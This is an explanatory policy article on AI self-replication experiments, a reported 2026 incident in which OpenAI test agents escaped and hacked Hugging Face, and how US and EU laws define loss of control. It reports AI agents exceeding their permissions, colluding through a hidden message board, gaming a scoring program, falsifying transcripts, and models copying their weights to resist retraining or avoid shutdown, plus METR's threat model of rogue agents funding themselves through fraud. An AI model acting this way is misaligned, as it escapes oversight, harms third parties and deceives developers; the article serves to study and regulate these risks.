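In December 2024, Pan, Dai and two colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models had copied themselves. The researchers gave each model an agent program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

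A 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10. Neither model refused. Because there were only ten trials per model, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent.

In some failed trials, the Llama system did not account for a copy needing its own running model, and it once started a dummy server in place of one. In another failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model, which ended the attempt.

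The researchers told the systems to copy themselves, so the copying was closer to obedience than to loss of control. They also started each system in a folder containing its own weights and code. In the main trials, the system made the copy on the same machine, and in earlier runs it used a second computer on the same local network. The systems therefore didn't have to obtain their weights or get into somebody else's computer, which are the steps that a developer's security should make hardest.

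The same objection applies to the most dramatic result, in which a system avoided shutdown by copying itself. It did so only because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the system to replicate before stopping.

The experiment is defensible as a test of the ability to self-replicate, which OpenAI and Google had reported that their more advanced models lacked. Pan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's safety guidelines at the time treated "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk. The experiment's instruction was ten words long, which is fairly minimal, so a law that borrowed OpenAI's phrase could have covered two models that anyone could already download.

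### Testing the steps separately

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. It splits replication into parts, with 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In some tasks, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud company.

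AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by the summer of 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. AISI warned that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

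Good scores on separate tasks can overstate a model's ability to complete the whole sequence. If a model had a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each of four stages, and the outcomes were independent, it would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

The number of tries matters too. In the original RepliBench results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups, but the score counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds only 6.7 percent of the time can reach 50 percent on that measure:

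1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 50 percent

This is a fair way to judge a system that can retry unnoticed, but it greatly overrates one whose first failure would alert a security team.

The Fudan researchers argued for testing the whole replication process at once. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), points out that earlier evaluations tested only subtasks and had not found that AI systems could replicate. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights completed the process in 70 percent of the Fudan trials, but the researchers again gave it access to the target machine.

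### From a break-in to a working copy

By May 2026, AI systems could also break into the machine themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs at the research organisation Palisade Research. The researchers told an agent to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The target had one simple security flaw, no further defences and suitable chips.

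The open-weight models copied their own weights. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, produced a working copy in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. A Qwen model with 122 billion weights did so in 19 percent of such runs, but it refused 62 percent of the time, so it succeeded in 7 percent of all runs.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the runs it did not refuse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Neither could access its own weights, which stay on its developer's servers, so both installed the larger Qwen model instead. This was not strictly self-replication, and Anthropic could still have switched off Claude. But it shows how a closed model might leave behind a substitute with the same instructions, which a definition limited to a system's own weights would not cover.

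Progress was fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6 came out nine months later. Breaking in was usually easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, took full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but made a working copy in only 6.

Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. The researchers gave one instruction to the 27-billion-weight model on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each break-in used a different security flaw. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

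The chain shows that a copy can carry on its predecessor's work. It does not show that copies would multiply in the wild, because the researchers had placed a vulnerable computer with suitable chips in front of each one. The average number of further copies per copy, the *r* of the earlier arithmetic, depends on how many attempts a copy can make before somebody removes it:

*r* = attempts before removal × chance of success per attempt

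In Palisade's laboratory trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate, excluding refusals, fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. At 6 percent, a copy would need about 17 attempts on suitable computers to produce one new copy. Few servers reachable from the internet have the right chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

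### Breaking into a well-defended network

Because Palisade used easy targets, its results don't show whether an AI could get into a properly secured network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

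The models had some advantages. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also disabled their cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not apply to the models as the public uses them. That is less reassuring about an escaped model, because some safeguards are separate programs that a company runs alongside its model, and they would not leave with the weights.

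The result is strong evidence that AI can gain access to other people's computers, which is one of the steps towards escape. It is not evidence of sustained copying, because the test did not require the models to obtain their own weights, install them on the network or keep them running after defenders noticed. An ordinary company network also might not have enough specialised chips to run a frontier model. Opus 4.5 failed many times after breaking in, which is another reason not to treat access as replication.

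| Test | Did the AI have to gain access to a computer? | Did it make a working copy? | Did the copies make more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | No | Yes, in 5 and 9 of 10 trials | Yes, when told to |
| RepliBench, AISI | Only in separate, simplified tasks | Not tested as one process | Not tested |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, an easy target | Yes, in up to 33 percent of runs with a model's own weights | Yes, three copies in a row |
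| Zero Energy, AISI | Yes, a hard target without active defenders | Not tested | Not tested |

### Copying without being told

AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by December 2025, although models' ability to replicate had grown quickly. It defines self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". By that definition, RepliBench measures only the skills that self-replication requires.

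Air and colleagues summarise several other studies in which models tried to replicate themselves when researchers put them under pressure. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them.

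Greenblatt and colleagues found the highest rates of self-copying, also in 2024, after training Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. The gap suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the situation, which is somewhat reassuring, but a developer cannot foresee every situation in which a widely used model will operate.

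It can also be hard to tell an escape attempt from good work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service available to users while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. Starting another copy may be the sensible way to do this job. Copying is much more worrying if the agent ignores a limit on computing resources or an order not to replicate.

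AISI's finding of no spontaneous copying has also become less reassuring, because newer models sometimes attack computers without permission. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks, some through software or services that the target relied on, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Every action was simulated, but AISI ran the test because AI systems had already attacked real targets during evaluations, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. None of these attacks was self-replication, but a model that breaks rules to finish a task might also copy itself if copying would help.

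### Whether copies could survive removal

Releasing a self-replicating AI onto the internet to see whether it survives would be irresponsible, so METR instead reasoned through the obstacles it would face in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), which Longterm Wiki summarises and partly reproduces. METR uses "rogue" to describe agents that no person or organisation controls.

METR found no decisive barrier to such agents earning money or obtaining chips, though it had expected them to struggle with both. It calculated that agents with 5 percent of the market for business email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy chips at retail or rent them through shell companies. METR concluded that the agents could multiply until they were doing the work of thousands or even millions of people. If they had the skills of cybersecurity experts and hid their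 computers well, the authorities probably could not find and shut down all of them.

METR's researchers disagreed about whether barely capable agents would ever control the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, about $2.50 to $4 per chip per hour, that many chips would cost roughly $220 million to $350 million a year. The fraud income METR describes could cover that cost.

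Earning the money would be harder than the calculation suggests. The agents would have to compete with human fraudsters, and banks would freeze some of the agents' accounts. Governments could also tighten controls on chip sales once they realised what was happening. METR's analysis shows that large-scale survival is plausible, but not that it is likely.

Expert hacking skill was a large assumption in 2024. The Zero Energy result makes it much more plausible, although breaking into a network for a few hours takes different skills from hiding in one for months. In AISI's 2025 tests, models were weak at keeping access to computers, but those models are now more than a year old.

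An AI agent could copy itself many times before a company noticed. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A defender who knew what to look for could detect the copying sooner, because copying the 122-billion-weight Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes and then running the chips hard. But AI companies do both every day, so the activity might not look suspicious there.

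A rogue copy might not need to leave its developer, where the weights and suitable chips are already close together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A law that counted only copies on outside computers would miss rogue copies running inside the developer.

### Capability, attempt or sustained spread

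A model's ability to self-replicate is a good reason to test it and protect its weights, but poor evidence that anyone has lost control of it. A model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download already has this ability, at least against easy targets. A ban on every model that can copy itself would therefore come too late for the copies people already have.

Success rates in the experiments ranged from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the model, whether it already had access to the target, and whether the researchers counted refusals. Test results under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would mean little unless these conditions were stated, and the variation makes the ability to self-replicate a poor trigger for penalties.

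Leading developers have also stopped using self-replication as a trigger. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. The company downgraded that threshold to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up releases. A sceptic could object that companies had an obvious interest in removing a limit their models were about to reach.

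An unauthorised attempt at self-replication, even a failed one, is much better evidence of a problem than authorised copying. A reporting rule should depend on whether the system had permission to copy itself, which investigators can check against its instructions and access rights. It is harder to determine whether anyone "prompted" the attempt, since a demanding task or a message about replacing the system can lead it to copy itself without mentioning copying.

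Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers signs that a model is trying to send out its own weights. That provision would not cover an agent that installed a different model to continue its work, as Claude did when instructed to in Palisade's test, but the bill's provision on unauthorised access might.

A self-replicating model doesn't have to produce an identical copy. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models could reproduce by copying and altering their weights or by training offspring, and that selection improved later generations. Replicating by training offspring is still too difficult and expensive for large models. If that changes, a definition that covers only exact copies will be too narrow, while one that covers every model trained by another will include ordinary AI development. Limiting the definition to replication without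 permission would exclude most of the ordinary cases.

No experiment has shown sustained spread, the only one of the three that amounts to loss of control. A definition of loss of control should not depend on the system's goal, because a criminal could deliberately start a chain like Palisade's, and the AI Kill Switch Act might miss that case. A definition based on whether people could still find and stop the copies would apply no matter who started the chain.

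Officials would need a report of an unauthorised copy well before they could prove sustained spread. At the speed of Palisade's chain, an AI could produce about 80 generations of copies within the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline, if each copy found another vulnerable computer with the right chips.

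## How the definitions classify real and ordinary cases

The researchers who tested self-replication chose the target computers and could stop each run. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that had not agreed to take part. This break-in is more useful than any invented case for checking whether the definitions cover the events lawmakers worry about.

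### What a legal definition needs

A definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive only in relation to a law's purpose. If a town bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet, the ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out electric wheelchairs, and under-inclusive because it lets in people with loudspeakers.

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett sets out further requirements for legal definitions in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023). People should be able to tell whether a particular case falls under a definition, understand the definition without expert knowledge, and apply it with little effort. The definition should also stay usable as technology changes. Schuett found that definitions of "artificial intelligence" meet these requirements poorly, and recommended that lawmakers instead define specific sources of risk, such as particular technical methods, uses and capabilities.

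Threat definitions broadly follow this advice, but meeting one requirement often means failing another. Anyone with the records can check whether a training run passed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but that threshold excludes a small model that is good at hacking. The phrase "harmful to humanity" won't go out of date, but two officials could disagree about whether it applies to the same model. Drafters have to choose which mistakes to accept, based on how the law affects the people it covers.

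### Why vagueness is a bigger problem for a ban

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished contractors with fines and jail if they did not pay the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because employers paid several different rates and nobody could say how far a locality extended. A developer would have a similar complaint about the Sanders–Casar ban, because it is unclear which humans a model must match and across how broad a range of tasks.

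Vague laws also give officials too much choice over whom to punish, a problem the Court emphasised in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). If most leading companies own a model that arguably has one of the ban's precursor traits, a prosecutor could charge a company that annoyed the president and leave its rivals alone.

The Court tolerates more vagueness in civil laws and business regulation because the consequences of a mistake are less severe and companies can often ask a regulator what a rule means (*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, 1982). In the same case, the Court accepted that a law is less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. The ban's requirement of at least recklessness therefore helps, but only partly, because an engineer may know exactly how much a model speeds up research and still not know whether that counts as "greatly".

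A company unsure whether it must report an incident can file a report anyway, which takes some staff time, but if it is unsure whether a ban covers its next model, it has to abandon the model or risk prison.

Criminal penalties do not always make a vague definition dangerous. According to PolicyRisk, a wilful breach of an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could bring up to ten years in prison. But the company would first receive an order specifying what to stop, so its employees would not have to guess what "imminent catastrophic risk" meant to obey it.

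The phrase "could lead to", which connects the precursor traits to superintelligence, is probably the part of the ban most open to legal challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing rule that made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. Deciding whether today's model could lead to superintelligence requires imagining the future, so the ban looks more like the rule the Court rejected. A court might still uphold the ban by reading it narrowly.

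### What happened in July 2026

In May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It meant most of the agents to work alone, and many to work without the internet. Some began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

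On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

One of them, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of these tasks. Some were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on a task started a new message board, and other agents found it within hours.

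*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

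Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced this on 21 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

The outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked and how to fool it. OpenAI (2026) had at first believed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but they had worked out how to produce those within about four hours of setting up the board. They expected the scoring program to reject an answer obtained by cheating. The program did not check for this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

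Some agents recognised that they were breaking rules. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated, then carried on after a fellow agent posted a "GO" message without the authority to do so. Others refused to join. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July. An internal research model was responsible for most of the rest.

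The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Because the transcripts were very long, the investigators had to read them with AI tools, which they considered often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Their account of the motive is the best available, but they did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or what its managers knew.

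### Three cases under six definitions

Two ordinary cases are useful for comparison. In the first, an operator tells a powerful commercial chatbot to write in plain paragraphs, and it produces a bulleted list. The second is NotPetya, a computer worm that copied itself from company to company in 2017. It contained no AI model and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

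| Definition | Deciding words | Hugging Face break-in | Bulleted list | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No, according to state officials | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, "critical safety incident" | "Loss of control of such model" | Probably | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, "loss-of-control scenario" | "contrary to its instruction"; "beyond the scope intended" | Yes | Yes | No |
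| AI Kill Switch Act, "covered incident" | "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | Probably, but open to dispute | No | No |
| Sherman's amendment 159 | "may possess"; "hacking" | Yes, if the Pentagon used the model | Only if the chatbot may be able to hack | No |
| Sanders–Casar ban, including precursor traits | "match or exceed"; "could lead to" | The model is probably banned, whatever it did | The same, if the chatbot can hack | No |

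Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts the bulleted list as a loss of control. It also covers the break-in most easily, since agents that attack another company have clearly gone beyond their intended scope. But the bill doesn't require companies to report incidents, so its definition, the broadest in the table, would have had no effect in July unless the Energy Department had asked OpenAI for the records.

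Amendment 159 and the ban classify models by what they can do, so they would treat the internal research model the same way even if it had never left its test environment. Supporters of a ban can fairly call this an advantage, because the ban would have applied before the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and investigators may want to examine it. But keeping the encrypted weights could be a crime under a ban on possession, whereas an order under the Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them.

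### Why SB 53 did not apply

SB 53, the only law in the table that was in force in July, did not require a report of the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reached the same conclusion more cautiously. Because nobody was hurt, only SB 53's item on models that deceive their developers could apply. They thought one could argue that the agents had used deception and that the test was not designed to produce it. The greatest obstacle to applying the item was that the incident must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the financial losses were small. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

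KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but SB 53's exclusion is narrower. It covers deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception, and OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking.

The evidence of deception became stronger in August. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined contained false records of what a command had done. These were small trials, however, and Greenblatt found that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A court would have to decide whether fooling the program counts as deceiving the company that runs it.

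The element of catastrophic risk is no clearer. One official could conclude that an attack with limited losses is far from a billion-dollar disaster, while another could argue that such a disaster is noticeably more likely when hundreds of unsupervised agents have spent days inside another company's servers. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law has the order backwards, since a developer must judge the risk before it has to provide the information that would let anyone judge it.

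California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November for creating a public nuisance, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Public nuisance law has no definition of AI danger. General laws like this can cover a case that a specialised statute misses, but the suit came four months after the hack, and the state has not yet won it.

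European law was also uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by results such as death or serious harm to property, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of shared software, with hundreds of packages. LawAI suggests that doubts about what must be reported may partly explain the difference.

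### Whether the FRONTIER Act would have brought an earlier report

The FRONTIER Act requires no injury for a loss of control, so it comes closer to covering the break-in. But the bill before the U.S. House does not define the term. OpenAI wrote that its models were reaching abilities that "could allow for real loss of control", which suggests it did not think July's events qualified. The *International AI Safety Report* would support that view, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. In ordinary English, though, a company has lost control of its agents if they attack a stranger's servers for three days without the company knowing.

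The answer would affect when the report was due as well as whether OpenAI owed one. If reaching the internet against the developer's restrictions is a loss of control, the 72-hour period arguably began when the internal team noticed it in late May. The government would then have heard about the problem about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If only the attack counts, the period began on about 20 July, and OpenAI made its public announcement within those 72 hours.

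### Whether the Kill Switch Act exempts the break-in

The AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the break-in its sponsors cite happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's technical report describes these evaluations as taking place in "controlled, isolated environments", which is close to the bill's wording.

The government could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment, but the text before the U.S. Congress requires one only for red-teaming. OpenAI could concede that the red-teaming ended when the agents escaped, but argue that "other structured testing" continued.

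A better argument for the government depends on the word "outside". If an artillery unit accidentally shells a village during an exercise, hitting the village is not part of the exercise. ExploitGym was meant to measure whether agents could break into the software they were given, so breaking into Hugging Face was outside the test, even though the test was still running. This reading also fits the exemption's purpose, which is to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely. Under OpenAI's reading, a company could avoid the law by calling any experiment a test.

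A court would probably side with the government about Hugging Face. The exemption might well cover the agents' messages to one another and their attempts to falsify transcripts, because these are harder to separate from the evaluation. The events of May took place during training, which the bill does not exempt, so the first unauthorised use of the internet might count even if a similar act during July's evaluation did not.

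The bill applies only to a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI never sold the internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so neither earned anything in 2025. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would not have applied to the break-in.

The more sensible reading is that OpenAI qualifies through its older products, and its duties then cover every large model it runs. Otherwise each new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release.

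The government would also have to show that the agents pursued a goal nobody at OpenAI intended. The investigation makes that easier, because some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to describe as trying to score well. But OpenAI knew of the attack by 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August. The investigators didn't publish their findings until 26 August, after using roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits. Until then, the leading account of the agents' goal was OpenAI's first one.

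### Why no definition covers the worm

NotPetya did ten times the damage of SB 53's threshold and replicated itself more successfully than anything else in these cases. It falls outside every definition because they all cover only AI. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, an AI must turn what it perceives into models and use them to formulate options for information or action. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires a system that can "infer" from its inputs how to produce outputs. NotPetya did neither, since it tried the same few techniques on every computer.

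This is a sensible result. Computer crime laws already cover worms, and a duty on AI developers to report them would achieve nothing.

The result is less sensible if somebody adds a small AI model that lets the worm find a new way into each computer. Suppose the model has 27 billion weights, like the one that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment, and that its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

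6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a seventeenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so neither would cover the model however much damage it did. The Kill Switch Act would exclude it too, because training it would cost far less than $100 million. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition has no minimum model size. But it might not cover a worm that follows a criminal's orders, since the worm is arguably obeying its operator, although police could still pursue the criminal.

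### Drafting repairs and their costs

LawAI recommends that California replace the judgments in SB 53 with observable events. A developer would report whenever a model got around its controls, carried out a cyberattack on its own or disrupted critical infrastructure, or someone gained unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if no one was injured. This would clearly have covered the break-in. California may well adopt something similar, because an executive order directs officials to recommend a wider definition.

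Requiring companies to report observable events would produce a large number of reports. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and an agent gets around some control in one session out of 10,000, the company would have 100 events to report each day. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and letting companies combine and anonymise them. That would keep the work manageable, but a pattern like the one in May could then wait for a quarterly summary and be reported only after the attack. The requirement also gives companies a reason not to look for these events, so LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable ways of detecting them.

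Another of LawAI's proposals would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to know whether the internal model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but under this change the duty would no longer depend on that. However, large developers would have to track many small models that pose little danger, and the change would not cover a capable small model from a company that has never trained a large one.

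Congress could fix the Kill Switch Act's exemption by ending it when a system affects a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. The exemption would then no longer cover the Hugging Face case, but it would still cover an attack on the developer's own network, such as the one that gave agents control of OpenAI's research cluster. A stricter version would require the developer to list the permitted computers before the test and would exempt only what happens on them. Companies could respond by listing every computer they own. Careful companies might also run fewer realistic tests, since a single mistake in the list could turn a test into a reportable incident.

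The FRONTIER Act needs a definition of loss of control. One possibility is a model acting outside the environment its developer authorised, for more than an hour, without the developer being able to stop it or knowing that it should. The one-hour minimum would exclude brief faults, but also an attack that did its damage in 50 minutes. Removing the minimum would include both. Reporting a brief fault does little harm compared with missing a fast attack, so the definition without a minimum is probably better for reporting, though not for penalties.

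The Hawley–Blumenthal definition could be narrowed to count disobedience only when the stakes are high. That would exclude the bulleted list, but also small deviations that the Energy Department could use to spot trends, and it might exclude some serious errors. For example, many hospitals forbid staff to write "1.0 mg" because a reader who misses the decimal point may give ten times the dose. A chatbot that ignores that formatting instruction could kill a patient, and whoever sorts the reports would need to know enough about medicine to see why it matters.

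For the Sanders–Casar ban, Congress could let developers ask the new department for a binding ruling before they start a training run. A company that described its plans honestly and received permission would be safe from prosecution, which would answer much of the objection about vagueness. But developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do, so the ruling would have to depend on the planned method and scale of training. If the finished model had a banned ability, the department would already have promised not to prosecute anyone for building it.

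## Whether the law should act before the harm occurs

Even if a law clearly defines which systems it covers, legislators must decide whether to pass it before serious harm occurs. Supporters of acting early argue that a loss of control could be permanent, that AI may improve faster than Congress can legislate, that companies spend too little on safety, and that officials without a statute improvise badly in a crisis. They often make these arguments together, but each supports different measures.

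### Whether people would get a second chance

Legislators usually write safety laws after an accident, once investigators have worked out what failed. This works only if the accident leaves legislators in control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect that superintelligence would not. According to Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares regard its arrival as almost certain doom and want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The Office of Congressman Sherman makes a similar point, saying that our ancestors were the last new level of intelligence to appear on Earth and that their arrival went badly for the Neanderthals.

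*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes Soares's comparison of AI with a bridge. Soares says some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20 percent and others put it above 90 percent, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety in this way. The comparison works well for the size of the risk but less well for what people would give up to avoid it. Drivers can use another bridge, whereas a ban on superintelligence would rule out any cures that only superintelligence could find.

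Some much smaller decisions about AI are also irreversible. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that officials may have no way to correct a mistake once a developer has published a model's weights or chips have left the country. By contrast, OpenAI could still deactivate the model responsible for most of the July break-in. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to regulate before a company publishes weights or lets AI improve itself without supervision, but a weaker reason to restrict a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers and can be withdrawn quickly.

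### Whether Congress can keep up

The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted Washington to help create international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The employees did not ask for a slowdown now.

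OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Zvi reproduces a count from the day of publication, when about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included several chief scientists, who know more than outsiders about how close automation is.

The past year's progress supports the concern that AI may advance faster than the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025) said that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was some evidence for each view. Most agreed that models could not carry out multi-day programming or research projects on their own. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face for three days. Congress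 has still not passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which it has had since September 2025.

Rapid progress also makes statutes go out of date sooner. If a bill takes two years to pass, its list of dangerous behaviours will describe models that companies have already replaced. This is a reason for Congress to start early with measures that collect information and prepare officials, and to be cautious about detailed prohibitions. Republican Senator Jim Banks asked for something similar in June when he urged the administration to account for self-improving AI in its voluntary tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). The think tank IFP recommends using the government's talks with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.

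### Who pays for safety

Sherman's office argues that technology billionaires have no financial interest in preventing AI from developing its own ambitions, so the government must pay for research on how to prevent it. This could be true even of a well-run company. In a hypothetical case, a research project costs $100 million and reduces the expected damage from AI accidents by $1 billion. If the company would bear only 5 percent of that damage, it would save $50 million by spending $100 million. It would probably turn down the project, even though the project would bring society ten times what it costs.

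Competition makes the problem worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. An American law could solve this dilemma among American companies, but it could not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are catching up.

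Sherman's office exaggerates when it says companies do "very little" research on preventing harm to society. Anthropic, for example, doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. But those safeguards mainly stop customers from misusing the model for hacking. A company has commercial reasons to prevent that, while research on whether a future model might escape brings in no customers.

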